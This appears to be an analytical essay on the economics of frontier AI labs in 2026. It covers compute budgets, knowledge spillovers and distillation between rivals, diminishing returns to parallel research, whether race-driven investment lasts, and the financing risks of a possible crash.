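Labs spend only a small part of their research computing budget on training the models they release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and 9.6 percent of that paid for final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The paper puts the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the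 labs never released.

### Why labs can share ideas but not a training run

Thousands of chips work together on a large training run. Each processes some of the data, and they combine their results before the next step. Chips that a rival is using to train a different model contribute nothing to the run. To pool their chips for one run, two labs would have to agree on a design and share the finished model, which is close to a merger.

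A lab can rent a competitor's chips, however, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. Those deals are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By the 2025 figures, moving 300,000 H100 equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have raised Anthropic's share from 19 to 24 percent. Renting therefore undoes some of the split by moving chips to the lab that will pay most for them. But the owner can keep the chips when it needs them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could put their own needs first.

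Even with the chips split, a large lab could also match a merged lab's final training runs by doing fewer experiments. Suppose a merged lab had all 6.1 million H100 equivalents, used half for research and training, and put 10 percent of that half into final runs. OpenAI could match those runs by putting in 35 percent of its own research and training computing power. That would leave 65 percent for experiments and other research instead of 90 percent, a cut of more than a quarter. Splitting the chips therefore mostly reduces experiments, where a lab can save money by learning from others.

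Unlike a chip, the same idea can be in use at several labs at once. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Labs now publish less, but ideas still spread when researchers talk to each other and change jobs. Sometimes a competitor only needs to learn that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute mile, since labs put effort into reproducing another lab's breakthrough once they know it can be done.

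Competitors can also learn from a stronger model by training their own models on a large number of its outputs, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this with its model Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges. That may amount to around 100 billion tokens of text, and about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of a model's reasoning ability to a smaller one.

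### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several labs followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1 and may have needed only a tenth of the computing power, though the figure for o1 is a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked.

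Open models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's revenue share halves within twelve weeks.

These lags are short for labs with so little computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If progress depended only on a lab's own resources and followed the square-root rule that Gan assumes, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would advance about a third as fast and fall further behind every month. A lab that remains a few months behind is advancing as fast as the leader, so it must be getting much of its progress from elsewhere.

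Epoch AI is more sceptical about the size of the effect. It estimates in its newsletter that distillation can cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A distilled model may also do well on the tests its developer trained it for and worse on everything else. Labs with plenty of chips can learn from smaller ones too, so spillovers don't only help labs that are behind.

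### From months behind to a value for k

A short lag shows that followers learn from the leader, but it doesn't reveal k, which measures what the leader learns from followers. When several labs built reasoning models after o1, OpenAI gained little from the parts of their work that repeated its own. Quick imitation can therefore mean both that knowledge travels easily and that rivals spend much of their money on duplication.

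k can be treated as the share of the rivals' work that is new, multiplied by the share of that new work that reaches the leader in time to be useful. If 30 percent is new and the leader learns 80 percent of that, k is 0.24. It is also 0.24 if 80 percent is new but secrecy limits the leader to learning 30 percent of it. Catch-up times would be much shorter in the first case, although the leader gains the same amount from having rivals in both.

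Some followers may not be copying the leader. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. A four-month lag therefore leaves about one month to find out what the leader did, which suggests that some followers had already started on the same idea. If so, a short lag is partly evidence of duplicated research.

Release dates can also understate the gap between labs. If the leader holds back its best model for six months and a rival matches it four months after its release, the rival is ten months behind the frontier. While the model is held back, competitors can't train on its answers.

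Research budgets are another rough measure. For every dollar that OpenAI spent on final training in 2024, it spent about $9.40 on other research computing. Z.ai spent about $7.10 and MiniMax about $3.40. If the whole difference came from learning what others had already worked out, Z.ai avoided about a quarter of the exploratory work and MiniMax almost two thirds. But the MiniMax figure includes a family of video models whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them, MiniMax's ratio could be as high as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

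These estimates also measure what followers learn from the leader. The leader probably learns less from small labs than they learn from it, though it may learn more from a near equal such as Google. If k were a quarter, competition would have to multiply total inputs by 2.2 to give OpenAI more than a merged lab would have had. If k were two thirds, it would have to multiply them by about 1.3.

Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that investment under rivalry is 1.5 to 3 times the efficient amount. The ends of that range match the thresholds for three equal labs at k = 0.5 and k = 0, but this is a coincidence, because the thresholds compare spending with a lone lab's. If a lone lab spent half the efficient amount, rivalry would multiply spending by 3 to 6.

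M is also measured in inputs rather than dollars, so higher prices reduce it. The table shows how large k must be for competition to help when the leader has OpenAI's share. The last column assumes a supply elasticity of 1.

| Competing labs' spending, compared with a lone lab's | k needed if prices stay the same | k needed if prices rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 0.59 |
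| 3 times | 0.07 | 0.41 |

If competition triples spending, the leader needs to learn almost nothing from its rivals as long as prices stay the same, but it needs about two fifths of their work if prices rise.

How much labs learn from each other can also affect how much they spend. In Gan's model of ideal open source, every lab publishes its findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Too much learning between rivals also slowed innovation in Goettler and Gordon's chip model. A policy that made labs share more would raise k, but it might lower M by making a lead less profitable.

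### Diminishing returns to parallel research

A third more effective input speeds up progress by less than a third. When ten teams work at the same time, none of them can build on results the others have yet to produce, and some will try the same thing. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the flow of new ideas is proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research under way and λ is between 0 and 1. Doubling the research raises the flow of ideas by 100 percent if λ is 1, by 68 percent if λ is 0.75, and by 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

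λ is hard to measure, so economists often assume a value for it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used 1 for their main results and 0.75 as an alternative. Studies comparing individual companies' research spending with their patents often find an elasticity of around 0.5, which is also the value Gan assumes for computing power.

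The table shows how fast the frontier moves with three equal labs and k at 0.5, compared with a single lab whose pace is 1.

| M | Leader's effective input | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

In this calculation, λ changes how much is gained or lost on either side of the break-even point, but not the break-even point itself. With M at 2 and λ at 0.5, the frontier moves about 15 percent faster, so progress that would have taken a single lab two years takes about 21 months. If rivalry brings in no new inputs, the same progress takes about 29 months. Strongly diminishing returns therefore weaken the zero-sum case against splitting as much as they weaken the mobilization case for faster progress.

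### The value of different approaches

That calculation adds up all the research that reaches the leader and applies diminishing returns to the total, as if every lab were working through the same list of ideas. If each lab has its own list, diminishing returns apply to each lab separately. Suppose λ is 0.5 and competition brings in no new money. A single lab with 1 unit of inputs produces 1 unit of results. Three labs with a third of a unit each produce 0.58, or 1.73 in total. If half of the rivals' results reach the leader, it has 1.15 units and moves 15 percent faster than the single lab. The split helps the leader whenever k, the share of rivals' results that reaches it, is above 0.37.

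The patent studies give some support to this version, because they measure how returns diminish inside one company, while λ in Jones's model describes a whole economy. If the company-level figure is 0.5 and λ is closer to 1, several companies get more out of the same research budget than one does. But AI labs keep many of their methods secret, so results based on patents may not apply to them.

A single lab could also get the same benefit by setting up three independent teams and letting each follow its own ideas. It would then have all 1.73 units of results, but its managers might not tolerate the apparent waste. Google merged its two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 when it came under pressure from OpenAI. A company with one budget has to choose between competing proposals, and a researcher whose idea loses can take it elsewhere only if there is another lab.

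Variety matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each of three approaches has an independent 20 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. If three labs each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all try the same one.

Labs with few chips have more reason than frontier labs to try new methods. They can't win by training a larger model in the usual way, and they lose much less money when a risky training run fails. Epoch AI mentions two methods from DeepSeek, one that reduces the memory a model needs while running and one that makes reinforcement learning cheaper. DeepSeek published both, so larger labs could use them too and benefit from a smaller rival's research.

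But most of the best-known advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. The value of some ideas only becomes clear in large experiments, and improvements such as the transformer save more computing power the larger the model is. Suppose testing an idea at scale costs $100 million. A lab with $300 million can test three ideas, but four labs with $75 million each can't test any. Splitting the pool adds variety only if each lab can still afford experiments large enough to test its ideas.

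Competition doesn't guarantee variety either. After the Bell break-up, inventors tried a wider range of approaches, but governments responding to Japan's Fifth Generation project mostly backed the same few. AI labs turned to reasoning models at about the same time, once o1 showed they worked. A lab has less reason to spend years on its own idea when it can easily copy a rival's success.

Automated research could make differences between labs more valuable. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an AI researcher could run in parallel, given enough computing power. A lab with more chips would then have more researchers. But copies of the same model may tend to propose the same ideas and miss the same errors, in which case each additional copy would contribute less. A rival's model, trained differently, might find what they overlook.

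## Does money raised by a race last?

Rivalry could raise what labs spend this year and still add nothing over a decade, if they later cut their spending by the same amount. Suppose a lone lab would spend $10 billion a year on chips, while rivals would together spend $15 billion a year for four years and then, after a bust, $5 billion a year. After four years, the rivals have spent $60 billion and the lone lab $40 billion. Both totals reach $80 billion after eight years, and the rivals' total is higher at every earlier date.

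Because chips wear out, equal spending can result in different amounts of computing power. In the table, chips work in the year the labs buy them and for the next three years.

| End of year | Total spent, lone lab | Total spent, rivals | Working chips at cost, lone lab | Working chips at cost, rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |
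| 6 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 8 | $80 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |

The rivals lose their lead in working chips after six years, two years before the totals are equal. They would lose it after five years if chips lasted only two years, and after seven if chips lasted six. Chips also improve, and the rivals spend most of their $80 billion early. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, the historical rate that Epoch AI found, their money buys 24 percent less computing power over the eight years than the lone lab's $80 billion.

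Knowledge lasts longer than chips. If labs do research in proportion to their working chips and keep everything they learn, the rivals stay ahead in accumulated research until the middle of the tenth year, three and a half years after they lose their lead in chips.

In this example, rivalry brings spending forward rather than adding to it only because the bust takes spending below what the lone lab would have spent. If the rivals had cut back to $10 billion a year instead of $5 billion, their total spending would have stayed $20 billion above the lone lab's for good. A bust therefore doesn't prove that the extra money was temporary, because that also depends on how far spending falls and for how long.

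### Railways, fibre and the Moon

Three earlier booms left very different things behind.

| Boom | Rise | Fall | What remained usable | Who lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1840s | Annual investment from under £10 million in 1844 to about £44 million in 1847, around 7 percent of national income | About a quarter of the peak by the early 1850s | Most of the roughly 4,000 miles of line added from 1844 to 1850 | Shareholders, as share prices fell by about two thirds |
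| US telecoms, around 2000 | Annual capital spending roughly doubled from 1996 to 2000, to over $100 billion | About half the peak by 2003 | Fibre that carried internet traffic for decades | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers |
| NASA, 1960s | Budget from $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966 | $3.3 billion in 1975, about two thirds lower after inflation | Launch sites, test facilities and technical knowledge | Workers at NASA's contractors |

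Competition between companies was part of Britain's railway boom. Established railways built branch lines to keep rivals out of their territory, and in 1846 Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new line. Companies never built around a third of the lines authorised during the boom. Britain would have built many of the others eventually, so some of the investment probably just came early. But the track kept carrying trains regardless of what its owners had paid for it.

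Telecoms companies overbuilt partly because they believed a claim, spread by WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Goswami cites estimates that American companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre and that 85 to 95 percent was unused at the peak. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. By 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that other companies could build services on it that they could not have afforded before, and the spare capacity took about a decade to fill.

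NASA's funding depended most directly on a rival. The United States would probably not have paid for a Moon landing in the 1960s without competition from the Soviet Union. NASA's budget began to fall three years before the landing, as the most expensive development work ended and the Vietnam War and social programmes competed for funds. NASA then cancelled the last three landings it had planned. Apollo's early orders for integrated circuits helped the chip industry grow, but nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. Public funding for the Fifth Generation race also dwindled within about a decade.

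The AI race has no single endpoint, so companies have less reason to stop after one success. But if one lab pulled so far ahead that its rivals gave up, the fear of losing, which had attracted the money, would disappear.

### Chips age faster than track

Goswami calls the AI boom a "productive bubble." Investors may lose their money, but he thinks the infrastructure will probably outlast the companies that paid for it. He draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who found that investors in past technological revolutions financed new infrastructure well before businesses learned to use it fully.

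The usual reply is that chips don't last as long as railway track or optical fibre. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper published by a Georgetown University institute, puts their useful life at one to three years, although companies typically spread the cost over five or six. Its evidence includes an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used AI chips last one to two years, or three at most. Chips can also become obsolete before they fail. According to the paper, Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100, which came out two years earlier.

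The paper then calculates how much longer depreciation schedules raise reported profit. If a company buys $50 billion of hardware, the annual cost is $16.7 billion spread over three years, or $8.3 billion spread over six. The longer schedule therefore raises reported profit by $8.3 billion a year for the first three years. If the company keeps buying $50 billion of hardware every year, the gap grows to $25 billion in the third year and disappears by the sixth, when both schedules charge $50 billion a year. Longer schedules therefore raise reported profit mainly while spending is growing, as it is now.

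For frontier AI, the number of working chips matters more than reported profits. Constant spending keeps twice as many chips running if each chip lasts six years instead of three.

Evidence from the market suggests that one to three years is too short an estimate of a chip's useful life. Fortune (2025) reports that Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. It also reports a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, which says that software updates have made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, and that labs still need older chips to serve customers. theCUBE Research describes chips that train models for two years, do demanding customer work for two more, and then move to cheaper work.

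The H100 was still in demand in 2026 and offered the best value for some training jobs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Companies disagree about how long servers last. In the same quarter of 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate and Meta lengthened its own, according to Hashrate Index, a vendor's site.

However, old chips hold their value partly because new ones are scarce. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a large second-hand market is unlikely, because a buyer needs power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have these are mostly the ones that would be selling. It also argues that where power is limited, owners will replace H100s with chips that do more per watt. In a crash, power would be easier to get and fewer companies would be buying replacements, so old chips might run for longer, but at much lower prices.

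Buildings and power equipment, like railway track, can outlast the company that paid for them. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* cites a McKinsey estimate that they account for about 40 percent of AI infrastructure spending. A new gas turbine takes five to seven years to arrive, so a site that already has power could be the most valuable thing a failed company leaves behind.

### Who was paying in late 2026

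The largest spenders can no longer pay for all their building from current income. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion, but its capital expenditure was 121 percent of the cash from its operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in about $42 billion again, it will be $21–31 billion short.

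The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Meta's free cash flow fell 91 percent year on year in the second quarter. Meta's free cash flow later turned negative, and Amazon's and SpaceX's were also negative in the third quarter. Microsoft was the exception among the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez compares.

Existing contracts make it hard for companies to cut spending quickly. According to Stanciuc, five companies have committed to spend more than $3 trillion, of which Meta accounts for over $800 billion. Alphabet's share of more than $1 trillion equals about six years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a separate Morgan Stanley analysis of seven companies, which found roughly $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance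 sheets and another $770 billion of debt and leases that do. The two counts cover many of the same contracts, so they shouldn't be added together.

On 30 October the Nasdaq index fell 2.9 percent, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from Intel. Lower share prices make it more expensive for a company to raise money, though they don't reduce the cash it already has. If Alphabet's shares are worth 12 percent less, it has to issue about 14 percent more of them to raise the same amount. This matters more than it used to because Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

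OpenAI depends even more on outside money. Goswami cites internal documents projecting an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, and says the company needs about $200 billion of annual revenue to become profitable by 2030. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs from revenue. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million, about 3 percent of its revenue, though it also has $895 billion of commitments.

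If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, the cloud companies would suffer too. The two labs account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fill, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. About half of the demand that appears to justify the construction therefore comes from two customers, one of which expects years of losses.

### Following Amazon's $8 billion

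*The End of the Foundation Model Era* traces one case of circular financing, in which a supplier's investment comes back to it as orders:

1. Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024.
2. Anthropic agreed to buy Amazon's Trainium chips and to pay for its cloud services, so some of the money came back to Amazon as revenue.
3. Anthropic raised more money at higher valuations, which rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026.
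4. By then Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, more than seven times what it had invested.

Only the $8 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic could pay for chips and staff. The other $52.6 billion of its stake's value is a gain on paper, which Amazon can spend only by selling the stake or borrowing against it. Amazon estimated the value using its own models, since Anthropic's shares did not trade on a public market. But outside investors led Anthropic's later funding rounds, so Amazon did not set the price alone.

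Anthropic got computing power it could use, but the arrangement made Amazon more vulnerable. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. Revenue from customers has since made the arrangement less important. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than twice Amazon's original $8 billion investment.

Telecoms equipment makers took a similar risk by lending to their customers. Lucent committed $8.1 billion, about 24 percent of its annual revenue, and later wrote off $3.5 billion in customer loans, according to *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. The paper puts Nvidia's investments and commitments in 2025 at 67 percent of its revenue. However, most of that was a newly announced $100 billion pledge to OpenAI, which the paper compares with a single year's revenue. Nvidia could also still reduce or delay a pledge, which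 Lucent could not do with money it had already lent.

### Forecasts of a crash

The economist Servaas Storm wrote in April 2026 that the "AI bubble is about to pop." In *Russell's Teapot* (Storm 2026), he gives four warning signs: AI companies running short of cash, a price war, trouble in private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), and higher energy costs and interest rates. He doesn't expect the money to last, but he accepts much of the mobilization argument's account of why it came, since he attributes much of the investment to fear of missing out.

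Several of those signs were real, but six months later the big companies had raised their spending plans. Investors had bought Alphabet's new shares, and lower prices had reduced Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth by only about $600 million. Storm also predicts that AI will do little for productivity, citing a survey in which about 80 percent of 6,000 companies reported no measurable effect over the previous three years. AI could do much less during those years, and his claims that language models cannot reason are out of date. His financial warnings are stronger than his technical ones, because companies can run short of cash even when their product works.

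*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes how a crash might happen and what Congress should do about it, but does not estimate how likely one is. In the milder scenario, most of the damage stays within the AI industry, as it did within technology after the dot-com boom. In the worse one, losses from unpaid debts spread through investment funds, insurers and banks, as in 2008.

Ramzanali's argument that the spending is unsustainable relies on a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI needs $650 billion of annual revenue to justify $5 trillion of investment over five years. He compares this with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $68 billion a year, about a tenth of the required amount. The gap was still large, but it was shrinking much faster than his figures suggest.

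There are good reasons to expect more spending, at least for a while. Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2 percent as its revenue doubled. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure may reach $300 billion in 2027. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest financial year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present to the early years of the company's cloud business, when it invested well before customers arrived.

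Those reasons don't rule out a later bust, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's model a larger boom leads to a deeper one. Even people who are right about a bubble find it hard to predict when it will burst. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, but the Nasdaq did not peak until March 2000.

### What a crash would leave for the frontier

Spending would fall much further than the supply of some inputs, at least at first. Memory makers have already built their factories, and with a gross margin of 87 percent, Micron could cut its prices deeply and still cover its production costs. With the supply elasticity of 0.16 estimated earlier, halving spending on memory would reduce the quantity supplied by only about 9 percent. Most of the lost money would come out of suppliers' profits. The drop in quantity would grow over several years as manufacturers cancelled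 new factories.

Labs that kept their funding could also rent chips cheaply. If rents fell by half, a lab whose budget fell by 40 percent could rent 20 percent more computing power than before, while one whose budget fell by 70 percent could rent 40 percent less. DeepMind and Meta's lab would probably be in a better position than OpenAI because their parent companies earn large profits from advertising, though shareholders would still press those companies to cut research.

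Ramzanali expects companies in a crash to halt data-centre construction, lay off workers and pause research spending. Research is easier to cut than service to paying customers, so it could shrink by a larger share than total computing power does. He proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for research that companies drop. That would keep some of the equipment in use, but it would help frontier research only if researchers could use enough of it for large experiments.

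A crash would also leave fewer labs. If total computing power fell by half and the number of equal labs fell from three to two, each survivor would have only a quarter less than before. The survivors could hire researchers from the failed lab, who would bring much of what they had learned. But the survivors would have fewer rivals to learn from and less reason to hurry.

Cheap computing capacity left by a crash would last for a few years at most. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing power to grow two- to threefold in 2026. If it does, between half and two thirds of it will be less than a year old at the end of the year. If a crash came then, the surviving companies could use most of those newer chips until about 2030, assuming the chips last four years. A longer slump would leave the companies with ageing hardware, and with suppliers that had spent those years cutting back.
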